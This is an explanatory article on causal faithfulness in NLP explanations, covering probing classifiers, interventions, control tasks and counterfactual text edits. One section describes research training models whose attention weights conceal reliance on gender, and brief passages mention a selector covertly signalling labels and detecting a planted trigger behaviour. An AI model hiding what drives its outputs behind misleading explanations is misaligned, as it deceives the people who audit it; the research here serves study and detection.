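# Causal faithfulness of explanations: what a model knows and what it uses to make predictions

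## What makes an explanation faithful, and why is that a question about causes?

Explainability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to describe how a model works in terms people can understand. A language model takes in text and computes an output, such as a label for the text or the next word. Language models need explaining more than most software does because no programmer writes the rules they use to compute their outputs. Developers design a network of simple numerical operations, and a training procedure adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that fix what each operation does) until the outputs on a large stock of example texts are right. Anyone with access to the finished model can inspect the weights, but reading millions or billions of numbers does not show why the model labeled a particular film review positive.

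An explanation of a prediction should show why the model made it. Many explanations don't, because they describe something that is true of the model but played no part in the prediction, or something that merely sounds right. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it accurately reflects the process that produced the prediction.

### From text to prediction

*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) surveys more than 110 explanation methods in natural language processing (NLP). It illustrates them with a short review: "This movie is great. I love it." The model in the example labels texts positive, negative or neutral, and it labels this one positive.

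Between the text and the label lies a chain of layers. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The first layer computes new vectors from these, the second layer computes further vectors from the first layer's, and the last layer yields a score for each label. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write the chain like this:

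a⁽⁰⁾ = x,  a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) for l = 1, …, L,  y = a⁽ᴸ⁾

Here x is the input, f⁽ˡ⁾ is the function that layer l computes, and y is the output. The intermediate vectors are the model's representations, also called activations or hidden states.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer's layers include attention, which computes a new vector for a token as a weighted sum of other tokens' vectors. The model computes these weights afresh for every text, and they add up to one. After a few layers, the vector at the position of "great" may therefore also hold information about "movie" and "love".

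### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose someone explains the label by pointing to "great" and "love". Most readers would accept that explanation because they would have used those words themselves, but the model may not have used them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful interpretation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", and much later work starts from this definition. The paper distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to its human audience. It traces the term "faithful" to a 1985 paper by Harrington and colleagues.

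Two extreme cases from Lyu and colleagues show how much faithfulness and plausibility can differ. A copy of all the model's weights is a perfectly faithful explanation because it leaves nothing out, but it doesn't help anyone understand the model. If people are asked which words they would rely on to label a review, and their own answer is then presented to them as an explanation of the model, they will find it entirely plausible even though it has nothing to do with how the model works.

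Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already have all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model in its vectors, functions and weights, but lack a description that a person can follow. Any usable explanation therefore simplifies, and a simplification can be wrong on some inputs. For that reason, Jacovi and Goldberg think strictly faithful explanations will probably never be found. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that an explanation can be faithful enough to be useful for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs.

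An unfaithful explanation is especially dangerous when it copies the audience's own reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing to give that judge.

An explanation can seem odd to people and still be faithful. If it attributes a sentiment label to "the" and "a", the explanation may be wrong, or the model may really depend on those words because of a quirk in its training data. People can't tell which is true by judging whether the explanation sounds reasonable.

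The definition is still loose because it doesn't specify what a network's "reasoning process" is or when two networks share one. Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness in 2020, and Lyu and colleagues found none in 2024. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers measure proxies for it, and their conclusions vary with the proxy.

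*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a stricter criterion, that reading a faithful explanation should make someone better at guessing the model's answers to similar questions. This is easy to test, but different processes can produce the same outputs. Lyu and colleagues give the example of sorting algorithms, which can put every list in the same order by different steps. A description of one algorithm would perfectly predict the output of another, yet be a false account of how that other algorithm works.

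*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also defines faithfulness in terms of a network's internals, specifically its circuits, the parts that carry out some task. A simplified causal model is an η-faithful interpretation of a circuit if it is an abstraction of that circuit and its output stays within an error of η across the task's inputs. The weights problem applies here too, since every circuit trivially counts as an interpretation of itself.

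### What a model encodes and why it predicts

Lyu and colleagues think much of the confusion comes from conflating what knowledge a model encodes with why it made a certain prediction. The first question might be whether a translation model captures the grammatical structure of the sentence it translates. Researchers often answer such questions by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, such as verb tense, from the model's representations. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, draw a similar distinction by asking which part of the computation a method explains. Probing covers the part from the input to the internal states, but not the part from those states to the output.

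Lyu and colleagues also class behavioural tests as addressing the first question, what a model knows, although these tests examine only outputs. If a model passes a test of difficult sentences about negation, we learn that it can handle negation, but the score alone does not show which factors led to any of its answers.

Lyu and colleagues' central claim is that "what is known" does not imply "what is used", though researchers often tacitly assume that the two coincide. Information is "known" here if someone can recover it from a model's internal states, which doesn't imply that the model believes or understands it. Information is "used" if changing or removing it would change the model's output, other things being equal. They argue that findings about what a model knows are correlational, while a faithful explanation has to be causal.

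1. A faithful explanation of a prediction reports the process that produced it.
2. To report what produced a prediction is to report its causes, the factors that made a difference to it.
3. Recovering information from an internal state establishes a correlation between that state and the information, and nothing stronger.
4. A model can encode information that makes no difference to its predictions.
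5. So evidence that a model encodes some information is not enough for a faithful explanation of its predictions. That takes evidence about causes.

The first step is only a definition. The second is a common philosophical commitment. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, in which explaining an outcome means identifying what made the difference to it and answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who only wants to forecast a model's behaviour on familiar inputs could reject this commitment, and correlations might be enough for them. The fourth step is an empirical claim. Lyu and colleagues base it on an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, whose models encoded tense and number even though neither was relevant to the task.

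Causality is part of the definition of faithfulness, so an explanation needs causal evidence before it can be called faithful. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) put the argument this way in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, and their version is better than the one in the survey by Lyu and colleagues. The survey's phrase, that faithfulness "establishes causality", gets the order backwards, because calling an explanation faithful does not show that it is causal.

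### Interventions, counterfactuals and confounders

A supplement to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes three whole numbers, i, j and k, and computes three internal values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output weights on these values are 0, 1 and 0, so the network outputs the second value, and the other two have no effect on the output.

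For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the network's cells hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. For 4, 2 and 3, the cells hold 6, 9 and 3, and the output is 9. The first cell and the output both increased. Over many inputs the two would correlate, and a probe would read the sum of the first two inputs, i + j, off the first cell without error. Someone who only watched the network run could easily conclude that it first adds i and j and then uses the result to compute its answer.

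An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an internal state, made to see its effect. If we run the network on 1, 2 and 3 again but overwrite the first cell with 100, the output is still 6, whereas overwriting the second cell with 100 instead changes the output to 100. The first cell correlated with the output only because both depend on i and j. A common cause of this kind is called a confounder, and it can make two things correlate when neither affects the other.

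When we claim that a network uses some information, we therefore need to specify where that information is. This network uses i and j in the input, since changing either number changes the answer, but it does not use the copy of their sum in the first cell.

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different. For the film review, we can ask whether the model would still have answered "positive" if the word "great" had been "OK". Lyu and colleagues describe testing this by replacing "great" with "OK" and leaving the rest of the review unchanged. If the probability of "positive" falls considerably, "great" was important to the original prediction.

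Joshi and colleagues arrange these ideas on a ladder borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung concerns whether A correlates with B, the middle rung whether changing A changes B, and the top rung whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the rung above. Even high probe accuracy is evidence only of correlation, the lowest rung.

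Probes can also miss information that a model uses. Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the numbers in a representation, were poor at identifying which squares held black discs, white discs or none. More flexible probes did much better, and interventions on the internal states supported the idea that the network used an internal record of the board.

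A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes could decode the board state from the model's activations if each disc was labelled "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black" or "white". Simple vector arithmetic on this representation was enough to control the model's behaviour. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), linear probes with the new labels reached accuracies between 90.8% and 99.5%, depending on the layer.

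| Case | Example | Does the probe find it? | Does changing it change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and used | i + j + k in the second cell of the adding network | Yes | Yes |
| Known and unused | i + j in the first cell | Yes | No |
| Used, but missed by the method | The board in Othello-GPT, when a linear probe looks for "black" and "white" | Poorly | Yes |

A successful probe therefore doesn't prove that the model uses the information, and a failed probe doesn't prove that the model lacks the information or ignores it.

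### How far the causal demand reaches

Confounders also sit outside the model, in the world that produced the texts. Gat and colleagues take a hiring model and ask whether it gives more weight to an applicant's gender than to experience. If the two go together in the applications, a correlation between gender and the model's scores cannot separate them. The quantity that matters is the causal effect of a concept T, such as gender, on the output of a model f:

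CaCE(T, t, t′) = E[f(x′) | do(T = t′)] − E[f(x′) | do(T = t)]

E is an average over texts x′, and "do" marks an intervention that sets the concept to a value. The formula compares the model's average output when T takes the value t′ with its average output when T takes the value t.

Gat and colleagues propose a minimum standard, order-faithfulness. An explanation method meets it if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger causal effect. They prove that any method working only from observed data can fail this standard. For every process that generates texts, there is a slightly altered process with an extra hidden confounder, and a model whose true ranking of effects is reversed between the two. The observed data look the same under both processes, so the method gives the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. The proof does not establish how often this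 happens with real models. They also prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals always rank correctly, but only if the approximations match a true intervention on average, which is hard to guarantee with real text.

Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their methods support. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. For example, they note that some readers take the verb "encodes" causally and others do not.

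*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) recasts faithfulness as the accurate attribution of causality to the model, but argues that this standard is incomplete. It considers a two-part model in which a selector highlights some words of a text and a predictor sees only those words. The highlighting seems faithful because the predictor receives nothing else. But the selector could choose a label itself and signal it through the pattern of highlighting, for instance by marking words near the beginning for one label and near the end for another. The predictor would then respond to the pattern, while a reader would assume that the prediction was based on the words themselves.

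To see whether such signals were possible, they trained a separate classifier to guess the models' decisions from the pattern alone, without any words. On a four-way news task, where chance is 25%, it was right 35% to 42% of the time. The pattern therefore carries some information about the decisions, but, as they acknowledge, this does not prove that the predictor uses it. Likewise, recovering information from a hidden state does not show that a model uses it.

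### Attention weights that hide a cause

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) deliberately tried to make attention weights misleading about which words cause a prediction. For example, a reader who saw a heat map of the film review with most of the weight on "great" and "love" would naturally conclude that those words produced the label, even if they had not.

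One of their tasks was to tell surgeons from other physicians on the basis of short biographies. They cut the number of female surgeons and male physicians in the data by a factor of ten, which made gender a useful cue. Their main recurrent model, which passes information along the text in both directions before it applies attention, reached 96.4% accuracy. With gender words anonymised it reached 93.3%. They then retrained it with a penalty added to its training objective:

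R = −λ log(1 − αᵀm)

The vector α holds the attention weights, and m has a 1 for each forbidden word (such as "he" or "Ms.") and a 0 for every other word, so αᵀm is the total attention on forbidden words. The penalty grows as that total rises, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. After retraining, attention on gender words dropped from 50.3% to 0.08%, and accuracy was still 96.4%.

We can infer that the model still relied on gender from the accuracy it kept, but a three-point gap is not overwhelming evidence. A second task provides stronger evidence. Its label was the gender of a biography's subject, which the researchers had assigned using only the pronouns. The same type of model scored 100% with pronouns and 63.3% without them. With the penalty, it put almost no attention on the pronouns and still scored 100%.

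Pruthi and colleagues also intervened by setting the remaining attention on the pronouns to exactly zero. The recurrent model was still right more than 99% of the time, because it had carried the information to neighbouring positions before attention was applied. A simpler model that could not pass information between positions fell to about 50% accuracy. Before the intervention, it had compensated for the tiny attention weights by enlarging the vectors they multiplied.

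The result shows that a heat map can display the attention weights correctly and still hide what drove the decision. Pruthi and colleagues trained these models to mislead, so it does not show that attention weights mislead in ordinary models, a question they leave open. Three graduate students looked at such heat maps for the physician-or-surgeon task, 50 examples from each version of the model, and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They answered yes for 66% of the predictions with the original attention and for none with the manipulated attention. They also rated how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 4, and gave the original 3.00 and the manipulated version 2.67.

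## Why does finding information inside a model not show that the model uses it?

Probing can find information that a model does not use, whereas a map of attention weights can miss information that it does use. In the late 2010s researchers used probes to build a large catalogue of what language models encode, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still counts probes among the most widely used tools for analysing neural networks.

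### How a probe is trained

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model encodes the tense of a sentence's main verb. The procedure, which *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes formally, has four steps.

1. Take a finished model and freeze its weights, so that the experiment cannot alter it.
2. Run sentences labelled "past" or "present" through the model, and save the representation of each one at a chosen layer.
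3. Train a separate classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the saved representation alone.
4. Test the probe on sentences it has not met, and report its accuracy.

The simplest probe is linear:

ẑ = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the saved representation, W and b are the numbers that training adjusts, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the labels. A more powerful probe is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with at least one non-linear layer between h and the prediction.

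A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret on its own. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8. Whether that is high depends on how often a guess would be right, on the probe, and on the labelled sentences. Some researchers therefore run the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights, and find that it can recover a good deal of information even from random features.

A probe's accuracy at predicting a property from one layer does not show that the model uses that property, because probing covers only the computation up to that layer. A researcher could remove all the later layers and get the same accuracy. Early researchers took high accuracy to mean that the model had learned the property, and low accuracy to mean that the property was missing or unusable. Some went further and treated a successful probe as evidence of how the model does its own task.

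For some purposes, the information only needs to be present in the model, whether or not the model uses it. Barez and colleagues accept probes for detection and for auditing whether a model stores sensitive information. They describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a model with a planted behaviour that a trigger sets off, in which a simple linear detector separated inputs with the trigger from ordinary inputs almost perfectly.

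### Tense that could not help

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) directly tested whether models need the information they encode. Their models did natural language inference, which means deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Tense could plausibly matter for this task, since what was true yesterday may not be true now. A researcher who found that such a model encoded tense might well conclude that the model relied on it.

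The researchers built a control dataset in which tense could not help a model tell one answer from another. From the 392,702 training pairs of a standard inference dataset, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They built two more control datasets in the same way, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained models on samples of the ordinary data of the same size.

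One of the models was an averaging BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sentence in both directions and represents it by the average of its internal states. The probe, a small MLP, was trained and tested on sentences that did not share the words that carried the property, so it could not succeed by memorising which verbs were past. The table gives the probe's percentage accuracy on this model.

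| Property | Ordinary training data | Property held constant | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93 | 82.79 | 50 |
| Number of the subject | 79.53 | 78.81 | 50 |
| Number of the object | 76.11 | 75.48 | 50 |

The other models gave similar results, and the largest drop in any comparison was 2.6 points. Training on only one tense also did not hurt performance on the main task. On inference questions written entirely in the past tense, the averaging model trained on the control dataset scored 65.1%, and its counterpart scored 63.5%.

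Most of the tense information came from the pretrained word embeddings the models started with, which are vectors that another system had learned for each word from a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the averaging model from random vectors and trained it on the full inference data, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. Whether tense was useful for the task again made little difference. With random starting vectors, the probe scored 63.1% after training on the control dataset, where tense was useless, and 63.8% after training on an ordinary sample of the same size.

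The experiment has two weaknesses. First, a parser sorted the sentences by tense, and its labels agreed with the probing benchmark's only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably ended up in the "past" dataset. Second, a model might use a property even if it was useless in training, and the experiment didn't test this by changing a sentence's tense to see whether the answer changed. The experiment does show that the probe gives nearly the same result whether or not the property could help with the task, so the probe can't tell us which properties a model needs.

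A synthetic version removes the parser and uses strings of the letters a and b as the premise and hypothesis. The hypothesis follows if both strings begin with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c at a random place after the first letter in a randomly chosen half of the strings. The c carried no information about the answer, yet a probe detected it with 90.3% accuracy, against a baseline of 50.2%, in a model that did the task perfectly. In another version, the c appeared exactly when the hypothesis followed, which made it a perfect clue, and the probe's accuracy was 100%, less than ten points higher than when the c was useless.

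In networks with fewer units, the probe recovered the noise less accurately, while accuracy on the main task stayed level. Spare capacity may be part of why networks keep information they don't use, though Ravichander and colleagues leave the causes to future work.

### Where idle information comes from

Inheritance is probably the easiest cause to understand. A model initialized with pretrained vectors starts with whatever information they encode, and a probe cannot distinguish that information from what the model learned on the new task.

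A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with the property it is meant to find. A sentiment model needs to recognise the word "great", and the word's identity is enough to predict that it is an adjective. A probe for parts of speech would then succeed even if the model had no separate record of grammar. As Ravichander and colleagues point out, a probe shows that something correlated with the property is encoded, but not what that something is.

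Information can also remain in a representation because an earlier step needed it or merely let it through, even though no later step uses it. Barez and colleagues call this "leftover" information. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) give an example in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, where the right procedure is known. They trained two-layer transformers on nested brackets such as ([{}]), where a model must close the most recently opened bracket first. The depth, or number of brackets still open, runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 through this example.

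A probe could recover the depth fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. But deleting the depth information from the internal states did not lower the models' accuracy on those versions. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 points, while blocking a randomly chosen link lowered it by 1.4.

Further interventions show that the directions carrying this kind of information are involved when the model determines where to attend, so this is a less clean case of known but unused information than it appears. Some of what the probe finds may be left over from that earlier step, and the information is unused only at a particular place in the network. The models are also tiny, and their task depends on finding a single earlier symbol. Sharma and colleagues expect that the split between what a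 model knows and what it uses could be weaker where a model has to combine several pieces of information.

### When the probe does the work

A probe can also succeed on information that the model doesn't use because the probe may compute the property itself. In the extreme case, a good enough parser could recover all of a sentence's grammar from the bare text, even though the text has no internal representation of that grammar.

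Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turn this worry into a theorem. They measure what a representation R reveals about a property T by the mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R. The model computes R from the sentence S and from nothing else, so R cannot tell more about T than S does: I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). Now assume that no two sentences ever get the same representations, which is mild, because the vectors have endless room to differ. Then S is in principle recoverable from R, and I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R). The two quantities are equal. A model's representations of a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself, whatever the model has or hasn't learned.

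The mere presence of information is therefore unremarkable, but the amount of work needed to extract it varies. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) had already proposed a way to test how much of that work a probe can do. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with such labels, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its label.

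The useful measure is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang call this selectivity, but researchers who alter internal states use that word for something else, so "control gap" is a safer name. A small gap suggests that the probe could have learned almost anything. These are Hewitt and Liang's results, in per cent, for the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018.

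| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Control gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the control task shows that the large MLP could learn an arbitrary labelling almost as well as the real one. The large MLP also tended to mislabel "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it had picked up one cue for plurals and another for names and combined them itself.

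The control gap can also reveal differences between layers that have similar probe accuracy. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a version of the network with untrained recurrent layers, but the control gaps were 31.4 and 20.6 points. The probe seems to have relied less on recognising individual words on the trained layer. Accuracy alone would suggest that training had taught that layer almost nothing about parts of speech.

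Pimentel and colleagues reject the reasoning behind control tasks. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer, so they recommend always choosing the most accurate probe, because it gives the tightest estimate of how much information the representation contains. They are right about the quantity of information, but their own theorem shows that this quantity is the same for every model that gives different sentences different representations, so measuring it reveals little about what a particular model has learned. They acknowledge this limit when they call for a formal account of how easily information can be extracted.

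*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different objection by questioning whether success on random labels must be due to the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on a control task, which made it look like the least trustworthy of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

Researchers still use adapted forms of control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will work when transplanted. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores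 1.

A wide control gap is good evidence that the probe is reading the representation and not just memorising. It doesn't rule out the other reasons a model might contain information it doesn't use, because neither the control task nor the probe involves the model's output. Ravichander and colleagues blocked memorisation by keeping the test words out of the probe's training, and their probe still found tense information that the model's task didn't require. Inspecting the probe's weights doesn't show what the model uses either. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that the features best aligned with a probe for truthfulness need not be the ones that drive the model's answers.

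### What a failed probe shows

Later layers can't use information that is missing from the state they read. But a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing. The first linear probes on Othello-GPT, a network trained on Othello moves, recovered the board state poorly even though the network represented it.

A linear probe can miss information that a representation contains. Suppose a representation holds two numbers, p and q, each either 0 or 1, and the property is whether they differ. A linear probe outputs "yes" when w₁p + w₂q + b > 0. To classify both cases correctly when the numbers differ, it needs w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. To classify both cases correctly when they match, it needs b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These requirements contradict each other, so no choice of weights gets all four cases right, even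 though p and q fully determine the property and a small MLP learns it easily. Such information is called non-linearly encoded.

Othello-GPT seems to be an example of this. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* points out, the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or "yours" and White is to move. If the network stores ownership and turn as two separate quantities, then colour depends on how they combine, just as the property above depends on p and q, and a linear probe for colour will do poorly. A model's later layers are non-linear, so they can use what a linear probe misses.

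Choosing a stronger probe brings back the earlier problem. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes on ELMo to predict which word each word in a sentence depends on syntactically. Their simplest probe scored 89.0% and an MLP scored 92.3%. They think such differences suggest that the simpler probe cannot extract some of the syntax. But the same MLP scored 93.0% on the control task, higher than on the real one. With these settings, the extra accuracy could come from non-linearly encoded syntax or from memorisation.

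One compromise is to score a probe on both accuracy and complexity, which measures how easily a property can be extracted. The evidence is mixed on whether models are more likely to use properties that are easier to extract. Belinkov cites a study by Lovering and colleagues (2021) that found ease of extraction correlated with models making predictions consistent with the property. But he also cites Tamkin and colleagues (2020), who found that the features probes extracted well were not the ones that mattered when the model was trained further.

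### Predicting the representation from the property

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual direction of probing because probe results for different properties are hard to compare. In wav2vec2, a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. This difference doesn't show that the speaker matters more to the representation, because the two tasks have different labels and differ in difficulty.

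Their encoding probe takes the properties as input and predicts the representation. For each short slice of audio they collected descriptions of the acoustics, the speech sounds, the speaker, the syntax and the words, and fitted a linear regression from all of these to the model's internal state. They measured the share of the variation that the regression failed to explain:

UV = SS_res / SS_tot = 1 − R²

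SS_res is the squared error that remains after the prediction, and SS_tot is the total variation in the representations. They then left out one group of properties, refitted the regression and measured the unexplained share (SS_res/SS_tot) again. The increase in that share is the variation that only this group explains.

The order reversed on this measure. In the basic speech model, acoustics and speech sounds both contributed more than speaker identity, although the speaker was easy to decode. The contrast was sharper in a version that Shen and colleagues had trained further to recognise speakers. A probe could still decode speech sounds from its top layers with above-baseline accuracy, but leaving those sounds out of the regression made almost no difference. Leaving out speaker identity raised the unexplained share to nearly one.

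The method also addresses the problem of correlated properties. When Shen and colleagues removed syntax from the regression for BERT, a transformer for text, the unexplained share rose even though word meanings were still among the inputs. So BERT's representations vary with syntax in a way that individual words do not explain. The size of each contribution is less certain, because it depends partly on how many numbers the researcher uses to describe each property, and a linear regression can miss non-linear structure.

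Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the encoding probe is observational and cannot establish what role a property plays in the model's computation. A property's share of the variation is a poor measure of that role. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that the share also depends on how simple and common a feature is and how early in training the network learned it. *Representation biases* (2025) adds that networks can spread a non-linear feature over many dimensions, so that it accounts for little of the variation even when the computation depends on it.

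It is just as easy to make the opposite error and assume that a model uses any information found inside it. In the small adding network described earlier, i + j explains all of the variation in a cell that has no effect on the output. For a language model, researchers can check whether the model uses a property by removing it inside the network, as in amnesic probing, or replacing it, and seeing whether the output changes.

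## How can one test whether part of an input affects the output?

A model's input is the easiest place to intervene. Researchers can edit a text and run the model again without access to weights or hidden states, so the method works even on a commercial model that outsiders can only send text to. The hard parts are deciding how to edit the text and working out what a change in the output means.

### One text, two runs

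To test whether "great" affects a model's output for the film review ("This movie is great. I love it."), a researcher changes only that word and compares the outputs. Averaging the differences over many reviews shows how much the word affects the output in general.

A model is easier to study than a patient, because a researcher can run it on the original and changed versions of a text, with the same weights each time, and see both outcomes. Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems*, give the example of a patient with gallbladder cancer, who either has chemotherapy or doesn't. Nobody can see both outcomes for that patient, so medical researchers compare averages over groups of patients instead.

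Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to "positive" for a text x, and let x′ be the altered text. Then:

effect on one input: Δ(x) = p(x) − p(x′)

average effect: (1/n) Σᵢ Δ(xᵢ), over n inputs

In a hypothetical example, the model gives the film review a probability of 0.98, which falls to 0.91 when we replace "great" with "OK". The effect for this input is the difference, 0.07.

An average effect can hide effects on individual inputs. If "great" raises the probability by 0.3 in half of a set of reviews and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half, where it is sarcastic, the average effect is zero even though the word affected every output. Someone who wants to know why a model turned down one job applicant needs the effect on that application, while an auditor checking whether the model favours men needs an average effect, such as CaCE (the causal effect of a concept, defined earlier).

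### Four ways to change a text

One entry in a table of numbers can be changed while the others stay as they are, but words depend on each other, so it is less clear what holding the rest fixed means for text. The usual kinds of edit test somewhat different things.

| Edit | The film review afterwards | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | This movie is. I love it. | What does the model do when the word is missing? |
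| Masking | This movie is ____. I love it. | Does the model need to know which word stands here? |
| Replacement | This movie is OK. I love it. | Does this word matter, compared with that one? |
| Rewriting | This movie is dull. I want my money back. | Does the writer's opinion matter, in whatever words? |

Deleting a word is the simplest method, but it shortens the text and often breaks the grammar. Masking keeps the length by replacing the word with a blank symbol. It makes most sense for a model such as BERT, which was trained on texts with blanks in them. Replacing the word with another can leave a normal sentence, but the new word can also affect the prediction. "OK" is faint praise, so part of the drop of 0.07 may come from adding "OK" rather than removing "great". If "excellent" replaced "great", the probability might not change at all, even if the model relies heavily on words of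 praise. Researchers also insert words, mainly to see whether a model mentions them when it explains its answer.

Deletion, masking and replacement work on single words. Calderon and Reichart distinguish methods that explain a prediction by the raw input from those that explain it by the concepts the input expresses, such as how the writer felt about the food. When a concept is spread over a whole paragraph, changing it requires rewriting the paragraph.

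### Restaurant reviews with one thing changed

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 real restaurant reviews in this way. Each rewrite was meant to change what the review said about one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keep everything else the same. In a toy example, the original is "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." To make the opinion of the food negative, the worker writes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter." Another version leaves out the lobster, so that the reader can't tell how the food was.

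The resulting dataset contains 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each text for every aspect, and five rated it overall from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value. Many of the edits were large, so a difference in the model's output is attributable to the concept rather than to any particular word.

Abraham and colleagues then trained BERT to predict the star rating and ran it on pairs of texts that differ in one aspect. The table gives the average change, in stars, when that aspect goes from negative to positive. The last column is the change in people's ratings.

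| Aspect | Change in BERT's prediction | Change in human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| Service | 1.42 | 0.98 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Noise | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that the model has captured the real-world effects. The effects rank in the same order in the model's predictions as in people's ratings, but service changes the model's prediction by nearly half a star more than it changes people's ratings. An explanation of the model based on what matters to diners would miss this difference.

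The pairs also let researchers grade explanation methods by comparing the effect a method estimates with the actual change in the model's output. Six established methods did poorly, and a crude baseline matched or beat almost all of them. The baseline finds another real review whose aspects have the labels the edited review should have, then estimates the effect as the difference between the model's outputs on that review and on the original.

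Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, consider human rewrites an imperfect stand-in for real counterfactuals, because the edits don't come from the process that produced the original text. They therefore define the process themselves, using a causal model that specifies which concepts influence which others and adds random noise. A language model then writes a text from the resulting values, following a template and using an assigned persona's voice. To make a counterfactual, they set one concept to a new value, keep the noise, template and persona the same, recompute every concept that depends on the changed one, and have the language model write the text again.

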